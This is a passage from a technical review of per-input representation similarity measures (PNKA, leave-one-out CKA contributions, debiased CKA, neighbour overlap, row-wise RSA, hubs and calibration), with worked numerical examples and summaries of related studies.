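| GloVe | 80.2 | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| GP-GloVe | 84.3 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| GP-GN-GloVe | 98.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

GN-GloVe and GP-GN-GloVe appear to have removed nearly all the stereotypes. Kolling and colleagues then computed PNKA between the original and debiased embeddings for each word in SemBias. GP-GloVe had changed almost nothing, which fits its small improvement on the test, while GN-GloVe and GP-GN-GloVe had changed some words considerably. Kolling and colleagues had expected the stereotyped words to change most, but in all three versions, words with a gender by definition changed most, though the methods should have preserved them.

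The test and the PNKA scores are compatible because the test only compares pairs with each other. The "waiter" and "waitress" pair can rank first because "doctor" and "nurse" have lost gender information, or because "waiter" and "waitress" have gained some. Kolling and colleagues suspected the second explanation and checked it by measuring how far each word's vector extends along the line between "he" and "she", before and after debiasing. GN-GloVe and GP-GN-GloVe mainly increased this amount for words that are gendered by definition, and did less to reduce it for stereotyped words. The words whose gender information changed most were also the ones with low PNKA.

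A simpler explanation for part of the increase is that debiasing could have moved "he" and "she" farther apart. The measurement takes the dot product with the difference between "he" and "she" and does not divide by that difference's length, so a longer difference would raise every word's measurement by the same factor. This can't explain why some groups of words changed more than others.

This experiment is better evidence for PNKA than the classifier experiments are, because the scores suggested an explanation that the standard test had missed, and a separate measurement supported it. A simpler score, the cosine between each word's old and new vectors, would not have worked. It was mostly between 0 and 0.5 for all three groups of words, which would suggest that debiasing had changed nearly everything.

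The results are less surprising for GN-GloVe than for the other methods, because a method that gathers gender information into reserved positions could be expected to alter the words with the most gender information. It is more damaging that stereotyped words kept most of their old relations to other words. Words such as "nurse" and "teacher" can still cluster together after a method has removed the direction that separates "he" from "she". In the 2025 version of the paper, Kolling and colleagues extend the analysis to sentences and again find that debiasing methods fail to remove biases from stereotypical examples.

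### Fairness for groups and for individuals

The 2025 version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, also applies PNKA to tabular data in which each row describes one person. It compares methods that pursue either group fairness or individual fairness. *Learning Fair Representations*, by Zemel, Wu and colleagues, defines group fairness as giving positive classifications to the same proportion of a protected group as of the whole population. Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly.

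Kolling and colleagues found that group fairness constraints mainly changed the representations of a small subset of people and left most of the others highly similar, while individual fairness constraints changed nearly everyone's representation by a fairly uniform amount. A single similarity score for the whole population could not distinguish a large change for a few people from a small change for everyone.

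The definitions make this difference plausible. Suppose a lender approves 300 of 1,000 applicants, including 40 of the 200 from a protected group. The approval rates are 30 percent overall and 20 percent in the group. Approving 25 more members of the group raises both rates to 32.5 percent, so the lender can achieve group fairness by changing 2.5 percent of its decisions. Individual fairness concerns how each person compares with similar people, so enforcing it may require rearranging the whole representation space. PNKA measures these relations between people, so it should be sensitive to such a rearrangement.

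A low score shows that a person's representation changed, but not whether the change was an improvement. In the lending example, the old representation might have placed some low-scoring applicants too close to likely defaulters, while the intervention might have moved others for no good reason. An auditor would have to look at the individual cases, and PNKA can help decide which to look at first.

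Kolling and colleagues also report that PNKA reliably predicts the behavior of models trained on the representations. This is useful when an organization reuses one set of representations for several tasks, because checking the outputs on one task doesn't show what will happen on the next. PNKA ignores rotations, which suits this purpose because a newly trained model can compensate for them. But it also emphasizes high-variance directions, so the prediction can fail for a task that relies on a minor feature, such as the second unit in the example with inputs a, b, c and d.

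## What does leaving one input out of CKA measure?

Another way to score an input is to compute CKA on the full set, remove the input, compute CKA again, and subtract the second value from the first. The difference is the input's *leave-one-out contribution*. Statisticians routinely use similar calculations, but no published paper appears to propose or validate this one as a score for individual inputs. The case for using it therefore has to rest on algebra and on experiments designed to study CKA itself.

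### Shares and contributions

An input's leave-one-out contribution differs from its *additive share* of CKA, which is the weighted PNKA score from earlier, wᵢ PNKA(i). The additive shares of all the inputs sum to CKA.

For example, if ten pupils average 80 points on a test and one of them scored 60, that pupil contributes 6 of the 80 points. But the average without that pupil would be 82.2, so the pupil's leave-one-out contribution is 80 − 82.2 = −2.2.

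To derive the contribution for CKA, let A be the sum of all the products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, B the sum of the squared entries of K, and C the sum of the squared entries of L, so that CKA = A/√(BC). Removing input i deletes row i and column i from both Gram matrices. The row and the column hold the same numbers and cross at the diagonal entry, which one must not subtract twice:

A′ = A − 2Kᵢ · Lᵢ + KᵢᵢLᵢᵢ

B′ = B − 2‖Kᵢ‖² + Kᵢᵢ²

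C′ = C − 2‖Lᵢ‖² + Lᵢᵢ²

The contribution is then A/√(BC) − A′/√(B′C′). One pass through the Gram matrices supplies everything needed to compute it for all N inputs.

These formulas center the remaining inputs using the averages of the full set. Exact CKA on the remaining inputs requires centering them again, because removing an input changes the averages. Recentering multiplies the middle term of each formula by N/(N − 1) and the last term by the square of that factor. The adjustment is usually negligible with 10,000 inputs but not with six.

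When the input accounts for only a small part of each sum, a first-order approximation is easier to interpret. Let pᵢ = ‖Kᵢ‖²/B and qᵢ = ‖Lᵢ‖²/C be the input's shares of the squared entries in the two matrices. The weight wᵢ from earlier equals √(pᵢqᵢ). Leaving aside the diagonal entry, which is one term among thousands,

contribution ≈ 2wᵢ PNKA(i) − (pᵢ + qᵢ) CKA

If the input has the same share in both spaces, this simplifies to 2wᵢ (PNKA(i) − CKA). The contribution is then positive when the input agrees better than the set as a whole and negative when it agrees less well. The contribution can therefore be negative even when the two models represent the input similarly. If CKA is 0.998, an input with a PNKA of 0.989 lowers it, and if CKA is 0.2, an input with a PNKA of 0.4 raises it.

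The approximate contributions of all the inputs sum to zero, because the weighted PNKA scores add up to CKA and the pᵢ add up to 1, as do the qᵢ. Contributions therefore rank the inputs around an average rather than dividing CKA among them, as additive shares do. Each contribution is also very small in a large set. For example, one photograph that Kolling and colleagues scored has a PNKA of 0.85 in a set of 10,000 where CKA is 0.925. If its weight is average, its contribution is about −0.000015.

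Dividing the contributions by 2wᵢ would put them on a common scale, but for inputs with equal shares in both spaces the result is just PNKA minus a constant. The contribution adds information when the shares differ, because it reflects changes in relative distance that don't affect PNKA. In the earlier example, where two of four points moved from (0, 1) and (0, −1) to (0, 2) and (0, −2), every input had a PNKA of 1 although CKA was 0.857. Leaving out one of the points that moved raises CKA to 0.943, or to 0.972 with recentering.

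### Two distant inputs

The factor wᵢ makes the contribution depend heavily on where an input lies. In the earlier example with inputs a, b, c and d, the first unit matched between the two spaces, the second was scrambled, and CKA was 0.941. Suppose we add e = (6, 0) and f = (−6, 0), with the same coordinates in both spaces. The averages are still zero. The sum of squares along the first unit rises from 16 to 88, while the second unit's stays at 4, so

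CKA = 88² / (88² + 4²) = 7744/7760 = 0.998

CKA is higher only because the new inputs have extreme values on the unit that matches. The two spaces represent a, b, c and d as before, and the second unit is still scrambled.

| Input | PNKA | Additive share | Contribution without recentering | Contribution with recentering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c or d | 0.989 | 0.045 | −0.0009 | −0.0011 |
| e or f | 1.000 | 0.408 | 0.0038 | 0.0058 |

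With recentering, leaving out f changes CKA by about 0.006, five times as much as leaving out a and in the opposite direction. Without f, the remaining inputs average 1.2 on the first unit, and their sum of squares around that average is 44.8, so CKA is 44.8²/(44.8² + 4²) = 0.992. Keeping the old average of zero would give a sum of squares of 52 and a CKA of 0.994.

The first-order approximation gives −0.0008 for a, which is close to the exact value without recentering, but it gives only 0.0017 for f. It fails for f because f accounts for 41 percent of the squared entries, which is too much to treat as a small change.

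Statisticians call an extreme observation's power to change a result its *leverage*. An input close to the mean has almost none, no matter how the two models represent it. The earlier input at (0.01, 0) in one space and (−0.01, 0) in the other has a PNKA of −1, but if we add it, its contribution is only about −0.000004. In size, that is less than a two-hundredth of the contribution of input a, whose PNKA is close to 1. Sorting inputs by contribution would therefore be a misleading way to find those the models represent most differently.

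When inputs have similar effects, their individual contributions also don't sum to their joint contribution. Leaving out e or f alone lowers CKA by 0.006, but leaving out both lowers it by 0.057, back to 0.941. Either one stretches the first unit enough to keep CKA high, so neither appears very important when judged alone.

### How much a few inputs can change CKA

CKA is much more sensitive to single inputs than its N² entries suggest, provided that the inputs are extreme enough. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a result about moving part of a set. Start with two identical copies of N centered representations and, in one copy, shift some of the points by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, CKA between the copies approaches a fixed limit. If only one point x moves, the limit is

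CKA → 1/(N − 1) × ‖x‖² / (average ‖xⱼ‖²) × √D

Here D is the *participation ratio*, an estimate of how many dimensions the representations effectively occupy. If λₖ is the variance along the k-th principal component, D = (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ². D equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and 10 when it is spread evenly over ten.

Suppose D is 10, N is 10,000 and x starts at a typical distance from the mean. The limit is √10/9,999, or about 0.0003. CKA falls from its maximum almost to its minimum, although 9,999 of the 10,000 representations have not moved relative to one another. But x has to move very far for CKA to fall this much. If x moves in a direction along which the other inputs do not vary, CKA is still about 0.71 when x has moved 56 times the typical distance from the mean.

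Davari and colleagues tested this on a nine-layer image classifier, using its representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images at the last layer before the output. They moved one image's representation at a time and averaged the results over ten images. CKA fell drastically, but only when they moved the image over what they call relatively high distances. When they moved a whole class, a much shorter distance was enough. They chose a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact, and CKA quickly dropped to nearly zero, while a single linear classifier could still label more than 90 percent of the images correctly in both the original and the shifted representations. Such a shift has no effect on a network's next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift.

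The leave-one-out contribution works well on a single extreme outlier of this kind. Removing the moved point makes the two copies identical again, so its contribution is close to −1, while removing any other point changes almost nothing. PNKA is less helpful here because the outlier shifts the averages and, as it moves farther away, comes to dominate every input's profile, so nearly all the scores approach zero. Recentering after each removal is essential even with 10,000 inputs, because otherwise the shift in the averages remains after the outlier is removed.

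Even if every input in a set contributes little to CKA, a new input could still change it greatly. The *breakdown value* of a statistic is the smallest fraction of the data that can make its value meaningless if those data points are bad enough. *Robust Distance Covariance* (2024) shows that for distance covariance, a related measure of dependence between two sets of variables, this fraction is only 1/n, or one data point out of n. This holds even in versions of the measure where a vanishingly small amount of contamination has a bounded effect.

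Davari and colleagues moved their points by hand and acknowledge that many applications may never encounter such shifts. But trained networks can produce something similar. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith studied why very deep or wide image classifiers contain long runs of consecutive layers with high CKA with one another in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022). They found that a small group of images produced unusually large activations and had coordinates on the first principal component orders of magnitude larger than the median.

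The dominant images shared a simple feature, such as a blue background. In another network with the same design but different random starting weights, they had white backgrounds. When Nguyen and colleagues filled a whole image with the color of its top left pixel, the activations grew even larger. This suggests the high CKA between those layers largely reflected how they represented background color.

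To test whether the dominant images caused the pattern, Nguyen and colleagues removed the most dominant 10 percent of images before computing CKA. The runs of similar layers disappeared in all three of the 164-layer networks they examined. In one of them, removing 1 percent was enough, which for CIFAR-10 is 100 of 10,000 test images. These images are like e and f in the six-input example. Leaving out one blue image would probably change little, because the others point in nearly the same direction, so a search that scores images one at a time could miss the whole group.

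Davari and colleagues found the same mechanism when they retrained a classifier to raise CKA between all of its layers and keep its outputs the same. Accuracy fell only from 85.9 to 85.5 percent. A plot of the last hidden layer showed that training had moved a group of images from a single class far away from the rest, although the training objective did not explicitly require this.

It is unclear how common dominant inputs are. Nguyen and colleagues found them in large networks trained on relatively small datasets, but not in smaller networks. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between pairs of vision models stayed stable over 500 random subsets of 10,000 images. This makes it unlikely that one or two images determined the values, but a dominant type of image could still have done so. For example, if 1 percent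 of photographs have a blue background, nearly every large subset will contain about that proportion of them.

Language models have a related problem within each input. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model's activations were averaged over all the tokens, or pieces of text, in an input, the cosine between almost any two words was about 1.000, even for random pairs. This happened because one token near the start had activations large enough to dominate the average. The remedy was to exclude the first token. CKA computed with individual tokens as the inputs may be affected in the same way, so this is worth checking.

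Changing how CKA measures similarity between inputs only partly limits the influence of outliers. Nguyen and colleagues tried other similarity functions and found that all were sensitive to the dominant images, though dot products produced the strongest pattern. In an artificial dataset, Davari and colleagues found that a function sensitive only to very short distances was unaffected when they moved half the points, but they warn that it may capture only trivial relationships. Scores that count shared neighbors limit an outlier's influence more directly, because each neighbor counts once, however far away it is.

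### What debiased CKA corrects

Researchers often use a *debiased* version of CKA, but it corrects a different problem, which comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix. As with PNKA, each input's similarity to itself adds a positive term to the numerator, even when the two spaces have nothing in common. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the contribution of these terms shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of inputs. It matters most when there are many units and few inputs.

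Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated the bias in ordinary CKA with random numbers. They compared a fixed set of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with unrelated sets of 10 to 250,000 units. An approximation they cite puts ordinary CKA at about 0.07 for the smallest set and 0.71 for the largest, although the true similarity is zero for all of them. Debiased CKA stayed near zero.

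The same bias affected real recordings. Murphy and colleagues compared brain scans of people viewing 720 images with the layers of two image classifiers. Ordinary CKA was almost as high when they shuffled the brain responses, pairing each image with the response to another. Debiased CKA was positive only for the correct pairing, and only in some brain regions.

The correction sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and changes how the remaining entries are centered. If Rᵢ is the sum of the other entries in row i and T is the sum of all the Rᵢ, each entry off the diagonal becomes

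K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − Rᵢ/(N − 2) − Rⱼ/(N − 2) + T/((N − 1)(N − 2))

Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two corrected matrices and can range from −1 to 1. For a, b, c and d, every Rᵢ is −5 and T is −20, so the correction adds 5/3 to each off-diagonal entry. Debiasing lowers CKA from 0.941 to 0.885.

Self-similarities on the diagonal also distort leave-one-out contributions in small sets. Without recentering, leaving out any one of the original four inputs raises ordinary CKA from 0.941 to 0.950, so all four have negative contributions even though they are equally well matched. CKA rises because the self-similarities' share of the numerator grows from 100 of 256 (39%) to 75 of 153 (49%). This is one reason to compute contributions with debiased CKA when the set is small.

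Debiasing does not correct for recording only some of the units. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA then tends to be too low, especially when the representations use many dimensions. With 200 neurons recorded from each of two populations that both use 300 dimensions, their formula predicts about 0.40 even if the full populations match perfectly. They propose a further correction. This mainly affects brain recordings, since researchers can usually record every unit in an artificial layer.

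Debiasing also does not remove the leverage of distant inputs, which depends on the off-diagonal entries. Adding e and f to the four inputs raises debiased CKA from 0.885 to 0.996, a larger increase than for ordinary CKA. Leaving out input f then lowers it by 0.014, while leaving out input a raises it by 0.002. Nguyen and colleagues used a debiased estimator throughout, and the dominant images still determined their results.

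## How do scores based on an input's neighbours work?

Scores based on neighbours find the reference inputs closest to an input in each space and compare the two sets. This discards most of the information about the sizes of dot products. PNKA and leave-one-out contributions both depend on those sizes, so a few high-variance directions or distant inputs can determine their results. Row-wise RSA, a related score, compares an input's distances to all the reference inputs between the two spaces, or only the order of those distances.

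### Membership, order and distance

*Neighbor overlap* is the fraction of an input's k nearest reference inputs in one space that are also among its k nearest in the other. *Jaccard similarity* divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct inputs in the two sets combined. If the overlap is o, the Jaccard similarity is o/(2 − o), so for a given k the two scores always rank inputs in the same order. Both scores depend only on which reference inputs are among the k nearest, so swapping the nearest neighbor with the k-th changes neither score.

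*Rank similarity* also takes account of the order of the shared neighbors. In the version that Klabunde and colleagues give in their survey, a shared neighbor that ranks r-th in one space and s-th in the other adds

2 / ( (1 + |r − s|) (r + s) )

to a total. A neighbor therefore counts most if it is close in both spaces and has the same rank. If the sets share m neighbors, one divides the total by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which gives identical rankings a score of 1. The survey warns that rank similarity can be high even when the sets have almost nothing in common. For example, if two sets of ten share only one input, and it is the nearest neighbor in both spaces, the score is 1. Some researchers therefore multiply rank similarity by Jaccard similarity, which is 1/19 in this case.

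*Second-order cosine similarity* uses the similarity values themselves. One pools the input's neighbors from both spaces, lists the input's cosine similarities to the pooled neighbors separately for each space, and takes the cosine between the two lists. PNKA does much the same with the whole reference set, and Klabunde and colleagues describe PNKA as a variant of second-order cosine similarity with k = N and a different similarity function.

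*Row-wise RSA* correlates the input's row in one dissimilarity table with its row in the other, leaving out its distance to itself. A rank correlation uses only the order of the distances, while a Pearson correlation also reflects their relative sizes.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that if no two distances are equal, the distances determine the order of the reference inputs around each input, and that order determines the neighbor set for any k. The reverse does not hold, because stretching the distances can leave their order unchanged, and reordering the neighbors can leave the set unchanged. But Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) prove in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* that agreement on the sets at every k guarantees agreement on the order.

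### One input, many scores

In the example with inputs a, b, c and d, the distances from a in space Y are 2 to b, 4 to c and 4.47 to d. In space Z, c and d trade places, so the distances are 2 to b, 4.47 to c and 4 to d. This small change produces very different scores for a:

| Score for input a | Information used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor overlap, k = 1 | Membership | 1.0 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 2 | Membership | 0.5 |
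| Jaccard similarity, k = 2 | Membership | 0.333 |
| Rank similarity, k = 2 | Order of shared neighbors | 1.0 |
| Second-order cosine, k = 2 | Cosine similarities to neighbors | 0.907 |
| Row-wise RSA, rank correlation | Order of all distances | 0.5 |
| Row-wise RSA, Pearson correlation | Relative distances | 0.935 |
| PNKA | Dot products | 0.941 |

The scores that use distances or similarities stay above 0.9 because 4 and 4.47 are nearly equal. The rank correlation is only 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the two distances differed by a millionth. The rank correlation is therefore sensitive to noise, but it can also detect differences that barely change PNKA. The rank correlation and the overlap at k = 2 are better guides if the later part of the network uses the second unit, and PNKA is better if it doesn't.

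With a large reference set, row-wise RSA mostly reflects the order of inputs that are far away. Among 10,000 inputs, only 0.2 percent of the pairs whose order affects the correlation include any of an input's ten nearest neighbors. One can restrict the correlation to near neighbors, but the result depends on how one selects them. For input a, the two nearest neighbors in Y are b and c. Using only these two gives a perfect correlation, because b is closer to a than c is in both spaces. Using the two nearest from each space adds d, and the correlation is 0.5 again.

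Pooling also shifts the chance level. Suppose an input has entirely different sets of ten neighbors in two unrelated spaces. In each space, that space's own ten neighbors are all closer to the input than the other ten, so the expected rank correlation over the pooled twenty is about −0.75. A correlation of zero would therefore indicate some agreement.

Second-order cosine has the opposite problem. If, in each space, an input has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to its neighbours from that space and 0.7 to its neighbours from the other, the score is 0.97 even if the two sets of neighbours have no members in common.

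### Changes in word meaning

Linguists were comparing neighbors word by word before machine learning researchers took up the idea. In *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) introduced second-order cosine similarity over near neighbors to measure how much a word's meaning had changed from one decade to the next. They applied it to word embeddings trained separately on text from each decade, mostly between 1800 and 2000, in English, French and German. They used 25 neighbors and got consistent results with 10 to 50. Others had already used similar lists of a word's similarities to other words, but mostly over the whole vocabulary.

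Hamilton and colleagues also aligned the embeddings of successive decades and measured the cosine distance between a word's old and new vectors. The neighbor measure gave nouns relatively higher rates of change in all six datasets, while the aligned measure tended to give higher rates to verbs. Earlier research had linked changes in nouns to culture and technology, and changes in verbs to more regular processes within a language.

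Six words with well-known histories followed the same pattern. "Cell," "virus" and "gay" showed more change on the neighbor measure, while "actually," "must" and "promise" showed more on the aligned measure. Part of speech is only a rough proxy for the cause of a change, and six hand-picked words are weak evidence. But the difference between nouns and verbs across thousands of words shows that two per-word scores can disagree systematically.

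The 2018 survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* classifies measures that compare a word with the whole vocabulary as global. PNKA belongs in this group, so a word could have a high PNKA score even if its close neighbors have changed.

### Graph embeddings and benchmarks

Graph embeddings represent each node of a network, such as a paper in a citation network, as a vector. *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2020) tested how much these vectors change between runs of the same algorithm, using 30 embeddings per graph and algorithm. Jaccard similarity over 20 neighbors showed that three of the algorithms, LINE, node2vec and SDNE, were unstable, yet second-order cosine was close to its maximum for all three. The study notes that these results don't contradict each other. Second-order cosine can be 0.97 even when the neighbor sets are entirely different.

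The 2020 study plotted scores for individual nodes against how central each node was in the network, but researchers usually report only averages. *Geometric instability of graph neural networks on large graphs* (2023) defines Jaccard similarity for each node and averages it over all nodes and pairs of models. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) also averages its neighbour scores over nodes. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues defines all the neighbour measures as averages, although it mentions that one could inspect the individual values.

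The ReSi benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues also tests only the averages. Neighbor measures did well on graph models, and Jaccard similarity was the best overall for vision models, but no measure did best everywhere. One test checked whether pairs of models with less similar representations also gave less similar outputs. For BERT language models that classify film reviews, the correlation was 0.56 for rank similarity, 0.54 for Jaccard similarity and 0.48 for CKA. For ResNet-18 image classifiers, the correlation was −0.15 for rank similarity and 0.36 for Jaccard similarity.

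Even a high correlation here would not validate the scores for single inputs. The average overlap could track how often two models disagree even if the inputs they disagree on did not have lower overlap than the others. The correlation also would not show which inputs have reliable representations.

### Item-wise RSA in memory research

Neuroscientists have used row-wise RSA because it gives each item a score that they can compare with whether a person remembers the item. In *Differential Mnemonic Contributions of Cortical Representations during Encoding and Retrieval*, Howard, Huang and colleagues (2024) scanned people while they looked at pictures of 360 everyday objects and silently named them. About a day later, the participants returned to the scanner, saw the names of 300 of the objects mixed with 100 new ones, and judged whether each was old or new. The analysis included 19 people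 and 72 brain regions.

For each brain region, the researchers built a table of similarities between the objects' activity patterns. They built two more tables from features that 162 online workers had listed for the objects, one for visual features such as color and one for categories such as "is a bird." They correlated each object's row in the brain table with its row in each feature table. A high correlation means that objects with features more similar to this object's also tend to have more similar activity patterns in that region.

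In three visual areas, this correlation was higher for objects that participants remembered than for those they forgot, regardless of the session. In another analysis, the relation between the correlation and memory depended on the session in 14 regions. During the memory test, remembered objects had higher correlations in all 14, and the difference was statistically significant in ten. During the first viewing, forgotten objects had higher correlations.

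Howard and colleagues conclude that stronger representations in parietal regions predict forgetting if they occur when a person first sees an object, and remembering if they occur when the person tries to recall it. The evidence for the first half is weak, because the difference during the first viewing reached p < 0.05 in only two of the 14 regions, neither of them parietal. The study also pooled about 20,000 scores, and a single object's score from one viewing is probably too noisy to interpret alone.

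*Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity* describes a similar analysis with 120 Mooney images, black-and-white pictures that are hard to recognize at first. It relates each trial's correlation between brain and model to whether the person had a sudden insight and later remembered the picture.

### Chance and the choice of k

Two neighbor sets can overlap by chance. If two spaces are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbors in one space has a k/(N − 1) chance of being among the input's k neighbors in the other. The expected overlap is therefore also k/(N − 1), or roughly k/N in a large set. For k = 10 and N = 10,000, this is about 0.001. In the four-input example with k = 2, it is 2/3, so input a's overlap of 0.5 is below chance.

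A single input's overlap also varies by chance. With k = 10 and N = 10,000, about 100 inputs (1 percent) would share at least one neighbor between two unrelated spaces, giving them an overlap of 0.1 or more, but probably none or one would have 0.2 or more. A small k also makes the scores coarse. With k = 10, the overlap can take only 11 values, which leaves thousands of inputs tied.

A larger k gives finer scores, but the scores increasingly measure whether the input belongs to the same broad group in both spaces. For example, two networks might perfectly separate 10,000 photographs into ten classes of equal size but arrange the photographs within each class in unrelated ways. At k = 10, the expected overlap is about 0.01, ten times the chance level. At k = 999, each photograph's neighbors are the rest of its class, so every overlap is 1.

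Soares and colleagues construct an example in which shuffling the points within a cluster leaves the overlap at 1. In another example, they move an entire tight cluster to a different part of the space, and the overlap stays at 1 because every point keeps the same neighbours.

The effect of k also depends on the size of the reference set. Shi and colleagues explain this in terms of the boundary between an input's k nearest neighbors and the rest. The overlap falls when some of these neighbors are outside the boundary in the second model and other inputs take their place. In a larger reference set, the k-th neighbor is closer to the input, so a smaller difference between the models can replace it.

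Earlier research found that the overlap between models falls sharply on larger test sets if k stays fixed, and inferred that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to k becoming smaller relative to the test set, since overlap stayed nearly stable in their experiments when k grew in proportion to the number of inputs. An overlap of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing k and the number of inputs. Computing the overlap for several values of k shows whether the models agree on close neighbours or only on broad groups.

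### Calibrated agreement between models

For most scores, the chance level has no formula as simple as k/(N − 1). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate it by shuffling. They randomly reassign one model's representations to the inputs, compute the score again, and repeat this many times. They then find a threshold τ that about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the original score s:

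calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

A score no higher than the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1.

The correction matters most when comparing models of different sizes, since wide layers inflate ordinary CKA. Overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on k and N. Searching all pairs of layers and reporting the highest value inflates both scores, since deeper models have more pairs to search. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying the same shuffle to every layer and taking the highest value for each shuffle.

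Gröger and colleagues used this calibration to reexamine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 images with captions. Before calibration, pairs with more capable language models had higher CKA and higher neighbor overlap. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for overlap at k = 10 stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors, but not on how far apart those inputs are.

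The correlation of 0.85 measures a trend across models. It does not mean that models share 85 percent of their neighbors, because overlap can rise steadily with capability and still be low.

Shi and colleagues dispute the result for CKA. They argue that calibrating the highest value over all layers can itself remove the trend, because the chance level of that maximum rises as representations use more dimensions. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, calibration changed the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from each model's features alone. When they compared fixed layers, at mid-depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction. It is therefore unsettled whether models also converge in their overall geometry, but the trend in neighbor overlap is not in dispute.

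*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same calibration. According to Shi and colleagues, it reports that models also agree on minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. This is limited evidence of agreement beyond close neighbors, because every such tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 percent of those that the vision and language models shared.

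Calibration by shuffling is a weak test of a single input's score. Shuffling destroys every relation between the two spaces, including shared classes, so a photograph of a cat can score well above chance just because both models place it near other cats. A stricter test would shuffle photographs only within their classes.

### Hubs and outliers

Counting neighbours should limit the influence of outliers, but it doesn't always do so when neighbours are chosen by dot product, as they are in many implementations. An input with a very long vector can have a larger dot product with many inputs than their true neighbours do. Suppose we add an input h = (20, 0) to the four-input example without centring again. Its dot product with a is 40, compared with 3 for b, so h becomes a's nearest neighbour by dot product, even though h is 18 units from a and b is 2 units away.

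A *hub* is an input that appears in the neighbor sets of many others. On average, each input appears in k sets, but a hub can appear in thousands, displacing other neighbors.

Soares and colleagues showed how much hubs can distort similarity scores. They compared a set of representations with a copy in which they had moved only 2 percent of the points, in random directions. They did this with 1,000 artificial points in 50 dimensions and with 10,000 images represented by a vision transformer, a common type of image model. As they moved the points farther, CKA fell to nearly zero, and so did neighbor overlap at k = 10 when they found neighbors by dot product. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, overlap stayed near 1.

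The artificial set shows why the overlap fell so far. About half of the 20 moved points should have a positive dot product with any given input. Once those points are far enough away, their dot products exceed all the others, and ten such points are enough to fill all ten places in the input's neighbor set. An input that has not moved can then have an overlap of zero, so a low score does not show that the model represents that input differently.

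Soares and colleagues caution that using distance does not guarantee robustness. They propose a *triplet similarity index*, the probability that two spaces agree on which of two inputs is closer to a third. The index averages one score per input, and each score is a form of row-wise RSA based on Kendall's rank correlation. For input a, the spaces agree on two of the three pairs of other inputs, so the score is 2/3. Chance agreement would give 1/2.

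Moving 20 of 1,000 points can lower the index from 1 to no less than 0.94, however far they move and however distance is measured. For an input that has not moved, the index can fall no lower than 0.96, because at least 96% of its comparisons involve only other unmoved inputs.

Hubs can also make overlap too high. Suppose one reference input appears in 3,000 of 10,000 neighbor sets in each space, and the sets it appears in are unrelated between the two spaces. It will be a shared neighbor for about 900 inputs, adding 0.1 to each one's overlap at k = 10. Calibration does not remove this effect, because shuffling assigns the hub's position in one space to a different input, so the two hub positions no longer belong to the same input. To find such hubs, one can count how many neighbor sets each reference input appears in, then recompute the scores without them.

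## Can neighbour agreement predict whether a representation is reliable?

Low neighbour overlap shows that two models place an input among different reference inputs, but not that either model represents it badly. Testing whether overlap predicts quality requires a separate definition of a good representation. *Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed one based on how useful the representation is for later tasks. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (Park, Julistiono and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory and experiments.

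### Reliability as average performance

Both papers concern embedding models, networks trained without labels to produce representations for other people to reuse. A user typically keeps the network fixed and trains a *head*, a small readout, for each new task. The *representation reliability* of an input x is the average performance on x over T such tasks:

Reli(x) = (1/T) Σₜ Perfₜ(x)

Perfₜ(x) measures the quality of the predictions for x on task t when every embedding model has the best possible head for that task. If x is a photograph of a fox, the tasks might be telling foxes from dogs, from cats and from trucks.

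Park and colleagues measure performance in three ways. The Brier score averages the models' predicted probabilities and adds up their squared differences from the correct label. Entropy measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread over the classes, and variance measures how much the models' predictions differ from one another. Entropy and variance don't depend on the correct label, so if ten models all mistake a wolf for a husky with full confidence, the wolf has the worst possible Brier score but the best possible entropy and variance. The experiments use the Brier score and entropy, while the theorems are about variance, so "reliable" in the theorems means that the models agree, whether or not they are right.

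### Different coordinates, same predictions

Park and colleagues prove that an input's coordinates can vary by any amount between models while every downstream prediction stays the same. Measuring this variation can therefore fail completely as a way to estimate a representation's reliability without any tasks. The same approach works reasonably well for ordinary predictions, because an output such as "70 percent cat" means the same thing in every model.

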